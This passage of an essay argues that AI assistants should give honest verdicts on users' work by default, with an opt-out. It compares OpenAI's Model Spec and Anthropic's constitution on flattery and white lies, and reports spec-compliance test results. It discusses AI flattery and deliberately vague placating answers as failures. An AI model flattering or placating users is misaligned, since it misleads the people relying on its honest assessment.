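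Another objection is that people often don't know what they are declining. A writer may ask only for spelling corrections because she assumes the story is sound. She expects to miss a few minor comments and hasn't considered that she might waste her only submission of the year on a flawed story. A man who asks for help with the slides for his business plan would probably still want to know that the business needs a license he can't get.

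If an assistant asked "Would you like to hear about a bigger problem?" only when it had found one, the question would give away the answer, as it would if a doctor asked patients whether they wanted their results only when the results were bad. Even if the assistant asked about every weak draft and a fifth of the good ones, a writer who was asked could be 83% sure that her draft was weak, assuming half of all drafts are. The assistant has to ask everyone, preferably before reading the work, "Should I comment only on the sentences, or also tell you if I think the story isn't ready?"

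People who sincerely want honesty have the most to lose if an assistant assumes users would rather not know. Few of Mobius and colleagues' students would pay to avoid a private verdict, and most receivers in Abi-Esber and colleagues' experiment with close pairs would choose to hear the criticism. People who dread a verdict also usually know it and can ask the assistant to leave it out, whereas those the assistant is sparing don't know there is anything to ask for. This difference favors giving honest verdicts by default and letting people opt out, except where silence would put someone else at risk.

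### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

The largest developers have written rules on much of this. OpenAI's Model Spec addressed flattery before the GPT-4o episode. In the February 2025 version, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*, OpenAI wanted its models to act as a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise".

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. It wants its models to be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and transparent, respect people's agency, and care about those their work affects (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The rule most relevant to verdicts is that the model should approach questions objectively by default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and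 developers can explicitly ask it to take a particular perspective, but it should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. Under this rule, the model should not give kinder feedback because a user says "I really like this story."

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI also warns against two opposite errors. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in situations they did not foresee, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants takes the decision away from them. OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might respond to information they lack or a chance to think again. It can point out that they may regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of their regret as a decision they have already made.

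The assistant should mention the story's broken ending to the writer, even if she seems to want applause, and then help her submit the story if she still wants to. 日本時事新聞 reports a related rule that the model should not turn a request for help into a lecture the user doesn't want.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its model Claude to have, addresses the same temptation. Claude may choose what to emphasize and deliver bad news compassionately, but it should not tell even white lies. Anthropic also regards it as a failure of honesty for Claude to placate someone with deliberately vague answers. That rules out the evasiveness of the more optimistic doctor in the Houston videos, even though that doctor never told the patient anything clearly false.

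Anthropic and OpenAI would reach the same verdict on the story, and both allow a pep talk if the writer asks for one. Anthropic's honesty rules apply only to sincere statements, so Claude can play an adoring fan at her request without lying to her. She can also ask it for blunt criticism. OpenAI would presumably treat the adoring fan as a perspective she has explicitly chosen. Neither company wants its model to present such praise as its real assessment.

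OpenAI and Anthropic differ more in how they arrive at these rules. OpenAI assigns each principle a level that determines who can change it. A user can override some principles only with an explicit instruction, but weaker ones also yield when the context makes her wishes clear. Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgment and character, and Mowshowitz thinks the October revision widened this difference. He regrets that OpenAI removed passages on kindness and loving humanity along with its guidance on style. If he is right that these passages concern more than style, the Spec now gives less guidance on how to deliver bad news to the writer, though OpenAI did add care for the people a model's work affects as one of its five values.

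OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how closely they follow it. In an independent test using Huang and colleagues' opening messages, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the second-lowest failure rate of the 26 models, but it still broke at least one requirement on 40.7% of the messages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 failed more checks than Grok-4.7, although it scores higher on general benchmarks.
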